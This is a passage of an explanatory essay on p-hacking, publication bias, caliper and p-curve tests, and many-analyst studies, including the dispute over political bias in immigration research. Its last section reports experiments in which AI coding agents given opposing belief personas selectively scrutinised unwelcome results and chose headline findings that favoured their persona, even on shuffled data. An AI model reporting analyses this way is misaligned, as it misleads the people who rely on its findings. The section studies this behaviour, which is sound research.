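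Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that many innocent researchers had to answer yes because of how the survey was worded. An unreported "dependent measure" could be a reliability check or a question from a post-experiment interview. The item about collecting more data did not distinguish between adding people to a study and running a new one, and almost every scientist uses the last result to decide what to run next.

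Fiedler and Schwarz also object that the survey measured how many researchers had ever used a practice, not how many studies it affected. If 60 per cent of researchers have left out a measure at least once, and those researchers do so in 10 per cent of their studies, the practice affects only 6 per cent of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association more precise questions, and asked those who admitted to a practice what percentage of their published findings it had affected. The estimates were far lower than the American admission rates. John and her colleagues also had some evidence that researchers who admitted to a practice used it infrequently. In their smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, 64 per cent of the admissions were to having done something "once or twice" and only 10 per cent to doing it frequently.

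If 60 per cent of papers report the best of five attempts and the rest report a single test, the z of 2 in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 0.69, which is weak evidence against the effect. If only 6 per cent report the best of five, the ratio is 4.2, which is evidence for the effect.

The lower figure may be too low. Only about 35 per cent of the German association's members took part, and they had to remember what they had done over their whole careers. Surveys also miss forking paths, because a researcher who ran only one analysis has no others to report.

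### Studies that nobody wrote up

Unpublished studies are usually impossible to count, but Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, could count them among 221 experiments run through a programme called TESS. TESS is funded by the US National Science Foundation and runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. It keeps a record of every experiment, so Franco and her colleagues could find out what had happened to each one.

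BITSS's *New Study Sheds Light on File Drawer Problem* reports that researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results. *Why Null Results Rarely See the Light of Day* (Mervis, 2014) reports that they wrote up 96 per cent of the strong results. Sixty-two per cent of the strong results were published, compared with 21 per cent of the null ones.

Most of the selection took place before any editor saw a paper, since journals eventually published about 65 per cent of the strong results that researchers wrote up (62 out of 96) and 60 per cent of the null results (21 out of 35). Researchers may still have been responding to editors if they didn't write up results they expected to be rejected, and the few null results they did write up may have been unusually interesting. Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra*, an article about the study, reports that nine researchers turned to other experiments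 instead of writing up their null results, and two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses with different evidence. Someone who read only one of those two papers would not know about the earlier failure.

The same records cast doubt on McCloskey and Michaillat's assumption that outside events ended the unfinished studies, because such events would stop studies with null results about as often as studies with strong ones.

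The figures also help a reader interpret the absence of a paper from a study she knows about. Suppose that researchers publish 62 per cent of significant results and 21 per cent of the rest, and that a real effect would give significance 80 per cent of the time. The study will then go unpublished 46 per cent of the time if the effect is real and 77 per cent of the time if it isn't, so a missing paper multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.60. In the earlier example of five registered laboratories, the lack of papers from four of them cut the ratio for a published z of 4 from 1,450 to 2.9. If the laboratories behaved like the TESS researchers, it would fall only to about 190.

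### What honest results look like

Few fields have records like those of TESS, but anyone can collect the test statistics that a field has published. To recognise distortion in them, we first need to know what an undistorted collection looks like. The usual model is

T = H + Z

Here H is the true effect a study measures, in units of the study's standard error, and Z is a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. H can vary from study to study in any way. If everyone reports T honestly, the t-curve is the distribution of true effects blurred by the bell curve. The blurring smooths out every jump and sharp peak, so the t-curve should have neither at 1.96, the threshold for significance.

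The caliper test checks for a jump in the number of results at the significance threshold, a z-statistic of 1.96. It compares the number of results just below the threshold, say from 1.86 to 1.96, with the number just above it, from 1.96 to 2.06. If researchers and journals did not favour significant results, the two numbers should be nearly equal. The probability that 65 or more of 100 results in the two bands would fall on the significant side by chance is about 0.2 per cent.

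The p-curve is the distribution of p-values, usually only those below 0.05. If there are no real effects and no p-hacking, the curve is flat, with as many values between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. Real effects produce more very small p-values. For an effect with a mean z of 2.8, about 74 per cent of the significant p-values are below 0.01 and only 3 per cent are between 0.04 and 0.05. Without p-hacking, the curve therefore never rises towards 0.05. If it does rise, researchers may have adjusted their analyses until p fell just below 0.05.

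Suppose a researcher repeats an experiment with new participants until the result is significant and discards the failures. Her first significant p-value has the same distribution as any other significant p-value, so discarding the failures doesn't change the p-curve below 0.05. The caliper test can reveal that results just short of significance are missing, but it can't show whether researchers or journals discarded them.

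*A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* used the same idea on 2,482 experiments by 245 online retailers, most of which compared two versions of a web page. The retailers could watch the p-value as data arrived, and the software moved a result to a section labelled "actionable" once p fell below 0.05. Frequent stopping at that moment would have produced a surplus of p-values just below 0.05, but the analysis found little or no sign of one. The paper also cites a study of more than 2,000 experiments on another platform, which concluded that over 70 per cent of experimenters stopped when p fell below 0.10. A reader's prior may therefore depend on who ran the experiments, even when the experiments are of the same kind.

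### P-hacking that leaves no trace

In *When is p-hacking detectable?*, the economist Stefan Faridani proves that some p-hacking produces exactly the t-curve of an honest literature, as does the publication filter described earlier. His simplest example is a researcher who calculates two test statistics for the same effect and reports the larger.

Suppose that the true effects in a literature follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two errors are independent. Each published statistic is then

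T = H + max(Z₁, Z₂)

The first part, H, follows a bell curve. The second part, the larger of two random errors, has a slightly lopsided distribution with a mean of 0.56.

In a second hypothetical literature, everyone makes one measurement and reports it. The true effects have that same lopsided distribution, with a mean of 0.56, and the errors follow the usual bell curve. Each published statistic is again the sum of a bell-curve part and an independent lopsided part, so the two t-curves are identical. The literatures differ only in which part is the effect and which is the error. Readers see only the sum, so no test can tell the two literatures apart.

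A reader would still want to know which literature she was reading, because among results with a T of 2, the average true effect is 1.15 in the honest literature and 0.85 in the hacked one.

This disguise works only if the true effects vary enough. For the best of k attempts whose errors have a correlation of ρ, Faridani shows that it is sufficient for the true effects to include an independent bell-curve component with a variance of at least

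(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

This comes to 0.5 for two independent attempts and never exceeds 1. If every true effect is zero, the best of eight independent attempts has a variance of only 0.37. Honestly reported results could not have a variance this low, because the error alone has a variance of 1.

P-hacking by choosing among standard errors can go undetected. Suppose no effect is real, and every researcher calculates the standard error in a way that halves it. All the test statistics double, and about 33 per cent of the results are significant instead of 5 per cent. But the t-curve, the distribution of test statistics across studies, is the same as it would be without p-hacking if the true effects followed a bell curve with a variance of 3.

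P-hacking only the insignificant results does leave a trace. Suppose a researcher reports her first result if it is above 1.96, and otherwise makes a second attempt and reports the larger of the two. She will always report a first result of 1.97, but she will report a first result of 1.95 only if the second attempt comes out lower. Let f be the height of the honest curve at the threshold and F the probability that a single attempt falls below it. Then the height of the reported curve is

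just above the threshold: f × (1 + F)

just below the threshold: f × 2F

The curve must jump unless F is 1. Since an honest t-curve can't jump, Faridani classes this kind of p-hacking as always detectable.

In practice, the jump may be too small to detect. For a real effect with a mean z of 2.8, F is 0.20 and the curve is three times as high just above the threshold as just below it. With no effect, F is 0.975 and the curve is 1.3 per cent higher just above the threshold. A caliper test would need nearly 200,000 results in its two narrow bands to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The jump is much larger if the researcher doesn't keep her near misses. If she makes up to eight attempts and reports the first significant one, or the last one if all eight fail, the curve is almost nine times as high just above the threshold, even with no effect.

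Rare p-hacking is difficult to detect whatever its form. If the true effects vary, a small distortion in the results can look almost exactly like a slightly different spread of true effects. Faridani shows that when the share of p-hacked results is about 1/√n, where n is the number of results, no valid test detects the p-hacking more often than it gives false alarms. For 10,000 results, that share is about 1 per cent.

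### Economics papers and medical trials

Faridani proposes a test that measures the distance between a t-curve and the closest honest one. Given enough data, it detects every distortion that can be detected from a t-curve. He applied it to 19,155 test statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals. The articles used either randomised trials or one of three methods for estimating causal effects from other data, and the test found significant distortion for all four designs.

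Older tests had produced confusing results on such data because of rounding. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the test statistic appears to be exactly 2, just above the threshold, but the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Many such results together create a false surplus at 2. When Faridani added random noise to the published figures to undo the rounding, seven older tests detected no distortion in any of the four groups, but his own test still detected it in all four. He calculated that rounding was too small a problem to explain his result.

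His finding depends on his own choice to centre the test on 1.96, where he expected p-hacking to matter most. Without this, the result was significant for only two of the four designs. The test also assumes that honest errors follow a bell curve, so a large number of badly calculated standard errors could produce the same result without any selective reporting, though such errors would also be a serious problem.

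The test found no sign of distortion (p = 0.99) in 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 medical trials, each with at least 100 participants. The data came from Cochrane reviews, where reviewers try to include unpublished results. This shows that the test doesn't find p-hacking in every dataset. The trials may still have left out many outcomes, as those in the Danish review did, because the outcomes that remain can still have a smooth t-curve.

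An analyst can sometimes calculate the minimum share of results that selective reporting has affected. But Faridani shows that an analyst can't use the t-curve alone to calculate the most that selective reporting could have exaggerated the effects. A jump in the curve is therefore much stronger evidence that the results are distorted than a smooth curve is that they were reported honestly.

### When p-hacking offsets publication bias

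In 2020, Simonsohn distinguished between fast and slow p-hacking. In fast p-hacking, each attempt can change the p-value a lot, as when a researcher discards an experiment and runs it again. Slow p-hacking changes the p-value a little at a time, for example by moving the cut-off for outliers or transforming a variable. Because the researcher can stop as soon as the result is significant, slow p-hacking tends to produce results that are barely significant.

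Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, study how each kind of p-hacking changes the average published estimate. In their model, journals prefer significant results. A researcher can draw a new estimate or adjust the one she has. Both have a downside for her, which is greater for larger adjustments. Fast p-hacking never reduces the bias in the average estimate and usually increases it. Slow p-hacking increases the bias if journals only slightly prefer significant results, but reduces it if the preference is strong.

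An example shows why. Suppose the true effect is 1 standard error and journals favour results above 1.96. The slow p-hackers push any result between 1.46 and 1.96 up to exactly 1.96. The fast p-hackers make one new attempt if their first result isn't significant, and report the second result whatever it is. The average published estimates are then as follows:

| | Journals publish only significant results | Journals publish 90% of other results too |
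|---|---|---|
| No p-hacking | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| Slow p-hacking | 2.24 | 1.08 |
| Fast p-hacking | 2.49 | 1.29 |

If journals publish only significant results, the average published estimate is far too high because only the luckiest estimates are published. Slow p-hacking adds estimates of 1.96, which are also too high but by less, so it lowers the average. If journals publish nearly everything, most of the p-hacked estimates would have been published anyway with their original, lower values, so p-hacking raises the average.

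A lower average doesn't make an individual paper more trustworthy. If there were no effect, the slow p-hackers in this example would report a significant positive result 7.2 per cent of the time instead of 2.5 per cent. Without p-hacking, a z of exactly 1.96 would have a likelihood ratio of 4.8 for an effect with a mean z of 2.8 against no effect. If p-hacking could have raised the result to 1.96 from anywhere above 1.46, the ratio is only 2.3.

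Cai and colleagues fitted a version of their model to two literatures: 328 studies of nudges and 113 papers on whether development aid increases economic growth. Nudges are changes in how people are offered a choice, such as making the healthy option the default. The nudge studies measure effects in standard deviations and the aid papers measure them as partial correlations, so the effect sizes in the two columns are not comparable.

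| | Nudges | Development aid |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated true average effect | 0.171 | −0.113 |
| Average published effect | 0.531 | 0.185 |
| Estimated published average without p-hacking | 0.959 | 0.121 |
| Estimated change in bias due to p-hacking | 54% less | 27% more |

The nudge results cluster visibly just above 1.96, as we would expect from slow p-hacking, but the aid results do not. Earlier critics had accused aid researchers of choosing control variables to get positive results. Cai and colleagues suggest that this practice may resemble fast p-hacking.

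They call the evidence suggestive and describe the reduction for nudges as "as much as" 54 per cent. The estimates of what journals would have published without p-hacking rest on the strong assumptions that true effects follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the precision of the studies. The main analysis also allows each researcher only one extra draw and uses only the most significant estimate from each nudge study and each aid paper. For nudges, the standard error of the difference between the averages with and without p-hacking is 0.178, so the reduction of 0.428 is quite uncertain. They stress that their results concern only the bias in published estimates, and that p-hacking can still create false positives, damage trust in science and distort researchers' incentives.

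### From a collection to a single paper

Suppose a reader wants to know the chance that p-hacking produced a paper's result. The paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 and comes from a literature in which 65 of the 100 results nearest the significance threshold are significant.

A caliper test that finds 65 results just above the significance threshold and 35 just below it can't show how many of the 65 are p-hacked, because that depends on where the surplus came from. If researchers pushed 15 results from just below the threshold to just above it, turning an even split into 65 and 35, then 15 of the 65 significant results, or 23 per cent, are p-hacked. If the surplus came from further away, perhaps because researchers ran new experiments after clear failures, then 30 of the 65 are p-hacked, or 46 per cent. If there were 65 honest results on each side and 30 of the insignificant ones were never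 published, then none of the 65 is p-hacked.

Even if the reader could settle on 23 per cent, that base rate would apply only to results close to the threshold. A paper in the same literature with a z of 5 would need a separate estimate, because small adjustments rarely produce a result that strong. The base rate is also only a starting point, which she should lower if the paper's analysis follows a detailed registered plan and raise if the paper omits the main outcome named in its protocol.

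## Experiments with human analysts

To learn more about how published results are produced, researchers have run a study whose true answer they already knew, simulated thousands more, and given many teams the same data to see how much their results would differ.

### The song that made students younger

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) ran the song study that Simonsohn later reanalysed with a Bayesian program. They set out to support an impossible hypothesis with methods that journals accepted. Their account of the experiment, quoted in *Using degrees of freedom to change the past for fun and profit*, reads like an ordinary psychology paper. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental called "Kalimba", then gave their date of birth and their father's age. Adjusted for father's age, the average age was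 20.1 years in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other group (p = 0.040).

A song can't change anyone's date of birth. Every sentence in the short version was true, but it left out details that Simmons and colleagues supplied later in the same paper. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, and had asked them about many other things, including their politics and whether they would enjoy eating at a diner. They checked the results after roughly every ten students and had no plan for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was 0.9 years and the p-value was 0.33.

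They then simulated researchers studying an effect that did not exist, starting with 20 observations in each condition. Some had two outcome measures and could test either one or the average of the two. Others could add 10 observations to each condition if the first test failed, or control for gender and look for different effects in men and women. Those with three conditions could compare any two or test for a trend across all three.

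| Flexibility | Chance of p < 0.05 with no effect |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5 | 9.5% |
| Ten extra observations per condition | 7.7% |
| Gender as a control or an interaction | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, any of which can be dropped | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

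If the four kinds of flexibility worked independently, the combined rate would be about 36 per cent. The actual rate is 60.7 per cent because the choices multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four comparisons of conditions give a researcher 72 possible analyses. If a reader knows only that such a researcher reported p < 0.05, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.607, or about 1.6, even if the researcher never misses a real effect. For a single test with 80 per cent power, it was 16.

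The simulation shows what flexibility can produce but does not measure how often researchers use it. Its figure of 60.7 per cent applies to someone who exploits all four kinds of flexibility in every study, and the surveys of researchers suggest that few do.

As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers, based mainly on disclosure. For example, authors would have to list every variable and condition, and also report the result without any control variables they had added. These disclosures would have immediately revealed the flaws in the song study. By the time they published *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018), they particularly emphasized preregistration.

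### When one analysis is enough

Gelman and Loken use an imaginary study of Democrats and Republicans to make a point about analyses that the researcher never ran. They also state this point in symbols. Let y be the data, T a test statistic and φ the full set of analysis choices. A researcher who preregisters her choices calculates T(y; φ), with φ fixed. One who runs many tests and keeps the best calculates T(y; φ_best(y)). The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually do this.

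A researcher who runs only one test can still have a false-positive rate above 5 per cent if she chooses the test after looking at the data. Suppose she plots the results for men and women, sees which group shows the larger difference, and tests only that group. If the groups are the same size and equally variable, she will always report the same result as a colleague who tests both and keeps the smaller p-value. With no real effect, each of them has a 9.75 per cent chance of a significant finding (1 − 0.95²).

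In the first of the psychologist Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception, 100 students tried to guess where a picture would appear on a screen. They beat chance for erotic pictures but not for others. Critics complained that Bem could have reported many other patterns. He and two colleagues replied that he had taken the hypothesis about erotic pictures from earlier research and had not explored the data to find it. Gelman and Loken accept this account of his motives but object that the hypothesis was loose enough to fit several results. If students had done significantly worse on the erotic pictures, for instance, he could have said that arousal interfered with their extrasensory perception.

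Nobody can check what Bem would have said. Gelman and Loken concede that it may seem unfair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, but they reply that anyone who uses a p-value has already agreed to consider data that never occurred. This is a fair reply to someone defending a p-value, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Measuring φ(y) directly would require giving the same researcher many different datasets without letting her remember the earlier ones.

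### One dataset, many teams

In a many-analysts study, independent teams get the same dataset and question, and each analyses the data as it thinks best. Because every team has the same sample, chance differences between samples can't explain why their results disagree. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher et al., 2023) describes one such study, in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on a single set of brain scans and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

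Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, applied the design to a long-running dispute in social science over whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. In 2018 the organisers, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke, invited teams of up to three researchers and offered co-authorship of the final paper to everyone who completed the tasks. The data came from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people whether their government should be responsible for things like health care, housing and a decent standard of living for the old.

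Every team began by reproducing a published analysis of 17 countries that had found no effect of immigration. The teams then received more years of survey data and several measures of immigration, and extended the analysis however they liked. The 71 teams, with a total of 158 researchers, submitted 1,253 statistical models, with a median of 12 per team.

The organisers converted each result to a common scale, the change in the probability that a person supports the programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were near zero, but the estimate at the 10th percentile was −0.071 (standard error 0.019), a fall of about 7 percentage points, and the estimate at the 90th percentile was 0.052 (standard error 0.011). The usual 95 per cent intervals would be −0.108 to −0.034 and 0.030 to 0.074, so a reader who saw only one of these results, with its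 interval, would think the other almost impossible.

Part of this spread may come from teams answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the data contained at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering areas as different as pensions and jobs. If immigration reduced support for housing programmes but didn't affect support for pensions, two teams could disagree and both be right. A one-point rise in the share of residents born abroad is also a different change from a one-point rise in yearly net migration.

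Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. This defends the experiment as a representation of published research, where a paper with a broad title may rest on one narrow measure. But it also means the spread of the estimates overstates how much analysts would disagree about a precisely worded question.

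### Did the analysts' politics matter?

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in the country where they lived should be "relaxed" or "made tougher", on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Nearly half the researchers chose 5 or 6, only 7.7 per cent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Breznau and colleagues concluded in 2022 that researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation in results. The economist George Borjas later looked at the public data and, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, noticed a correlation between opinions and estimates.

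*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in January, classes a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2. It puts the two teams that met both conditions in the pro-immigration group and classes the remaining teams as moderate.

| Teams | Number | Mean estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Mean score from reviewers |
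|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

The raw means of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differ in the expected direction, but only by 0.033. The difference is larger in the tails, with 11.9 per cent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates negative and significant on a one-tailed test, compared with 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

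Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline. The gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031 and a p-value of 0.008. Almost all of the increase came from controlling for discipline.

An invented example shows how a control can enlarge a gap. Suppose sociologists get an average estimate of 0 if they favour immigration and −0.08 if they oppose it, while political scientists get 0.08 and 0. The gap is 0.08 within each discipline. If three-quarters of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists and three-quarters of the anti-immigration teams are political scientists, the overall averages are 0.02 and −0.02, so the raw gap is 0.04 and controlling for discipline raises it to 0.08. For this to happen in the real data, discipline has to be related both to researchers' politics and to their estimates, in directions that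 offset the effect of politics. Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines differ in their methods and in the opinions of the people they attract. That makes discipline a reasonable control, but it doesn't explain why the two differences should offset each other.

They also explain that the 2022 analysis missed the association because it controlled for the features of each statistical model. If politics affects the results by affecting which model a researcher chooses, comparing only researchers who chose similar models will conceal that influence. The argument is sound, and it follows from the rule that once the procedure is known, the researcher's motive gives no further information about the result.

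To find out how politics might enter, Borjas and Breznau looked at five design choices:

- whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one measure of support
- whether to measure immigration as a stock (residents born abroad) or a flow (net migration)
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for people in the same country and year resembling one another
- whether to include every available country
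- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination an expected estimate, the average of all the estimates teams obtained with it. The adjusted gap in expected estimates was 0.058, or 68 per cent of 0.085. With another measure of a team's politics, the share was 54 per cent. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. This makes the result less informative than it looks, because when a single team uses a combination, the expected estimate is that team's own average, and the choices appear to account for the team's result whatever the real cause.

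Other participants had scored the teams' designs without knowing who wrote them or what results they gave. Moderate teams' designs scored highest on average, as the last column of the table shows. Borjas and Breznau note that reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the null result everyone had started from. They add that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

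The experiment also separated what researchers wanted to find from what they expected to find. According to Borjas and Breznau's supplementary materials, 55 per cent of the researchers thought beforehand that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes. This belief was almost uncorrelated with their views on immigration law (−0.08) and did not significantly predict their results. If the finding about politics is right, hopes influenced the analysts more than expectations did. But it isn't obvious what they hoped for. A reader of the newsletter post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) commented that some libertarians favour immigration because it might weaken support for welfare, and would therefore welcome a negative estimate.

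Borjas and Breznau call their study exploratory because nobody designed the experiment to test for political bias. A gap of 0.085 with a standard error of 0.031 has a z of about 2.7. For an effect with a mean z of 2.8, as in the earlier examples, the likelihood ratio would be about 43 if this had been the only analysis anyone could have reported, and 2.2 if it was the best of five independent attempts. Analyses of the same data are correlated, so the ratio for the best of five would lie between these two figures.

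### Four teams that did not count

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers exactly and then argued that they depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded the disciplines. The statistical model includes a separate control term for each category of team, such as two-person teams from different disciplines, so it compares teams only with others that share their categories. If a team is alone in a category, the term for that category fits the team's average perfectly, whatever its politics, and the team has no influence on the estimated effect of politics.

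Four teams were in this position. Their 80 estimates were part of the total of 1,253 but were effectively excluded. These estimates were contrary to the hypothesis of political bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include these teams, the association was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting from the 2022 paper.

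*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes a more general complaint from Auspurg and Brüderl. Statisticians speak of suppression when an association is close to zero in the raw data and becomes significant only after adjustment. Auspurg and Brüderl say that suppression is rare and often means the model is wrong, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. In their view, Borjas and Breznau had not given one. Auspurg and Brüderl then fitted 84 models and found a positive, significant association in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

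Borjas and Breznau had run a similar check and got the opposite result. They fitted 883 models, covering every combination of the options in their own tables, and found a significant effect of politics (p < 0.10) in 88.2 per cent of them. Neither percentage is strong evidence by itself, because the models in each set share the same 71 teams and differ in only a few details, so they are far from being 883 or 84 separate tests. If most of the models in a set share the coding that leaves four teams out, most of them will agree. Borjas and Breznau did try other codings of discipline, but one of these had 28 categories for 71 teams, which would probably leave more teams alone in a category than before.

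In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they argue that the critics have presented no new evidence that warrants a correction, and that the claim of a "coding error" is false. They also point out that the article had already acknowledged the small sample and the limits of reusing someone else's data.

Giving each kind of team its own term is a common and defensible way to control for discipline. But whether or not it was an error here, a conclusion about 71 teams is fragile if it depends on a choice of categories that prevents four of them from affecting the estimate. The remaining evidence for political bias is weak, though the critics have not shown that there was no bias. With a standard error of 0.031, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap only if it were about 0.087 or larger, which is some 70 per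 cent of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. A bias half that size would still be worth knowing about, but the experiment would usually fail to detect it.

In *The new rule in economics* (2026), Gelman was struck that the article starred results with p < 0.10 and that a table in the reply starred results with p < 0.20. A commenter answered that economists have long starred results at p < 0.10, though he found the 0.20 threshold brazen. Gelman thinks that an estimate only one standard error from zero is some evidence about the direction of an effect, as long as there is no selection. He would have preferred the authors to say openly that their data were noisy.

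### Inferring the critics' procedure

In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas returned the accusation. They observed that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust, and suggested that something other than the evidence might be biasing this record.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* describes checks of 110 articles from leading journals, in which 72 per cent of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. If each of the ten studies that Auspurg and Brüderl examined also had a 72 per cent chance of passing, the probability that all ten would fail would be about three in a million. So they almost certainly did not pick ten studies at random and report whatever they found.

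But the record may have innocent explanations. People who write critical comments usually pick papers that already look doubtful, and a comment saying that a study holds up is hard to publish. The record might also reflect a habit of searching for whatever specification makes a result vanish. A reader who had only the critics' verdict would have to weigh these possibilities, as with any other selected report. Here, though, the data and code are public, so she can check what happens to the association when the four teams are included. The critics' motives can't change the result of that calculation, although they might explain why nobody mentioned other calculations that came out differently.

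The dispute is thus itself a case of analysts reaching different conclusions from the same data, each with a reason for their specification. All three groups analysed the results of the same 71 teams. Breznau and colleagues found no influence of researchers' characteristics, Borjas and Breznau found a large influence of politics, and Auspurg and Brüderl found that this influence disappears under other reasonable choices.

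### Analysts with no need of a finding

The researchers in the immigration experiment had little reason to prefer one result to another. They would become co-authors whatever they found, and no editor would reject a null result. Their estimates still differed enough to support opposite conclusions. When a paper reports a single specification, a reader should therefore allow for more uncertainty than the standard error measures, even if she trusts the author completely.

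She can't learn from the experiment how much to allow for selection, because the organisers collected all the models that teams submitted, while a journal would print only a few. The spread of estimates does indicate how much room there is for selection. If someone wanted a strongly positive estimate and drew ten of the 1,253 models at random, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one gave 0.052 or more (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone who wanted a strongly negative estimate would have the same chance of finding one at −0.071 or below. Researchers who tried ten versions of their own model would have less choice, since those versions would tend to agree.

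Publication incentives could improve analyses as well as bias them. A researcher whose career depends on a paper has reason to look for a significant result, but also to check her code and choose methods that referees will accept. A volunteer who is one of 158 co-authors may not take that care. Every team had also just reproduced a null result, and Borjas and Breznau think this could have pulled the estimates towards zero.

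The organisers also did not record how each team arrived at its models. Borjas and Breznau suggest that a researcher with limited time may stop looking once the data seem to confirm a story she finds appealing. That would be a stopping rule applied to analyses instead of patients, and it could produce a political pattern without anyone intending one. Testing this would require a log of every specification a team tried and discarded. Human analysts seldom keep such a log, but it is easier to get one from AI agents, and researchers have since given AI agents the same immigration data.

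## Experiments with AI analysts

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and revise its work after seeing the output. Given a dataset and a question, it can do everything the teams in the immigration experiment did, from choosing variables to writing the conclusion. Those teams already had political views, which were confounded with their disciplines and training. An experimenter can assign an agent an opinion at random by changing a few lines of its instructions, then run the same agent again with no memory of the first attempt. Software can also log every statistical model the agent fits, including those it leaves out of its report.

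One difficulty with Gelman and Loken's argument about forking paths is that nobody could check what Bem would have said if his students had done badly on the erotic pictures. This is less of a problem with an AI agent, because an experimenter can change the data and run the agent again to see what it does.

### Beliefs without a request for results

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents data on four disputed questions. One was about immigration and support for welfare, and the others were about the effects of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass. For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of what the agent supposedly believes. No persona asked for a particular result, and all ended with the same instruction to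 analyse the data rigorously. Twenty agents worked under each persona, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round and looking at the results before planning the next ten. After 100 models, it chose one as its headline finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The immigration data came from the same international survey that the human teams used. Agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with an anti-immigration persona tended to report that it lowers support. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Opposing personas also diverged on the other three questions.

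Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any remaining relationship with support for welfare would be due to chance. The personas still produced a gap of 0.008. An agent cannot know in advance which analyses of shuffled data will favour its side, so the gap indicates that the agents were reacting to the results they saw, as Gelman and Loken suspected people do.

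The logs show that the two personas got nearly identical results in the first round on all four questions. The gap between them widened as the agents saw more results, and widened again when each agent picked its headline finding. On immigration, the results depended heavily on the measure. Estimates were usually negative when an agent used the stock of foreign-born residents and positive when it used the yearly flow of migrants. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents.

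In one pair of logs, two agents with opposite personas ran almost the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that unmeasured differences between countries had probably distorted the estimates, and planned to control for them. Either response would be reasonable from an analyst who would respond the same way regardless of the estimate's sign. The problem is scrutinising only the unwelcome results.

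Engzell had criticized the human experiment because teams measuring different things could disagree and all be right. Different measures can't explain the agents' disagreement, because a similar gap appeared when Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the same immigration measure on the same combined score.

They also compared their agents with the human teams and reported that the agents' gap of 0.020 was 72 per cent of a human "ideological gap" of 0.028. But they sorted the human teams by whether each expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, and labelled those that did "anti-immigration". Borjas and Breznau had found that these expectations were almost unrelated to researchers' opinions on immigration law and did not significantly predict their estimates. The human gap may therefore be largely noise. The agents also match the humans poorly on average z-statistics,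 which differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by only 0.6 between the two groups of humans.

### What reviewers can detect

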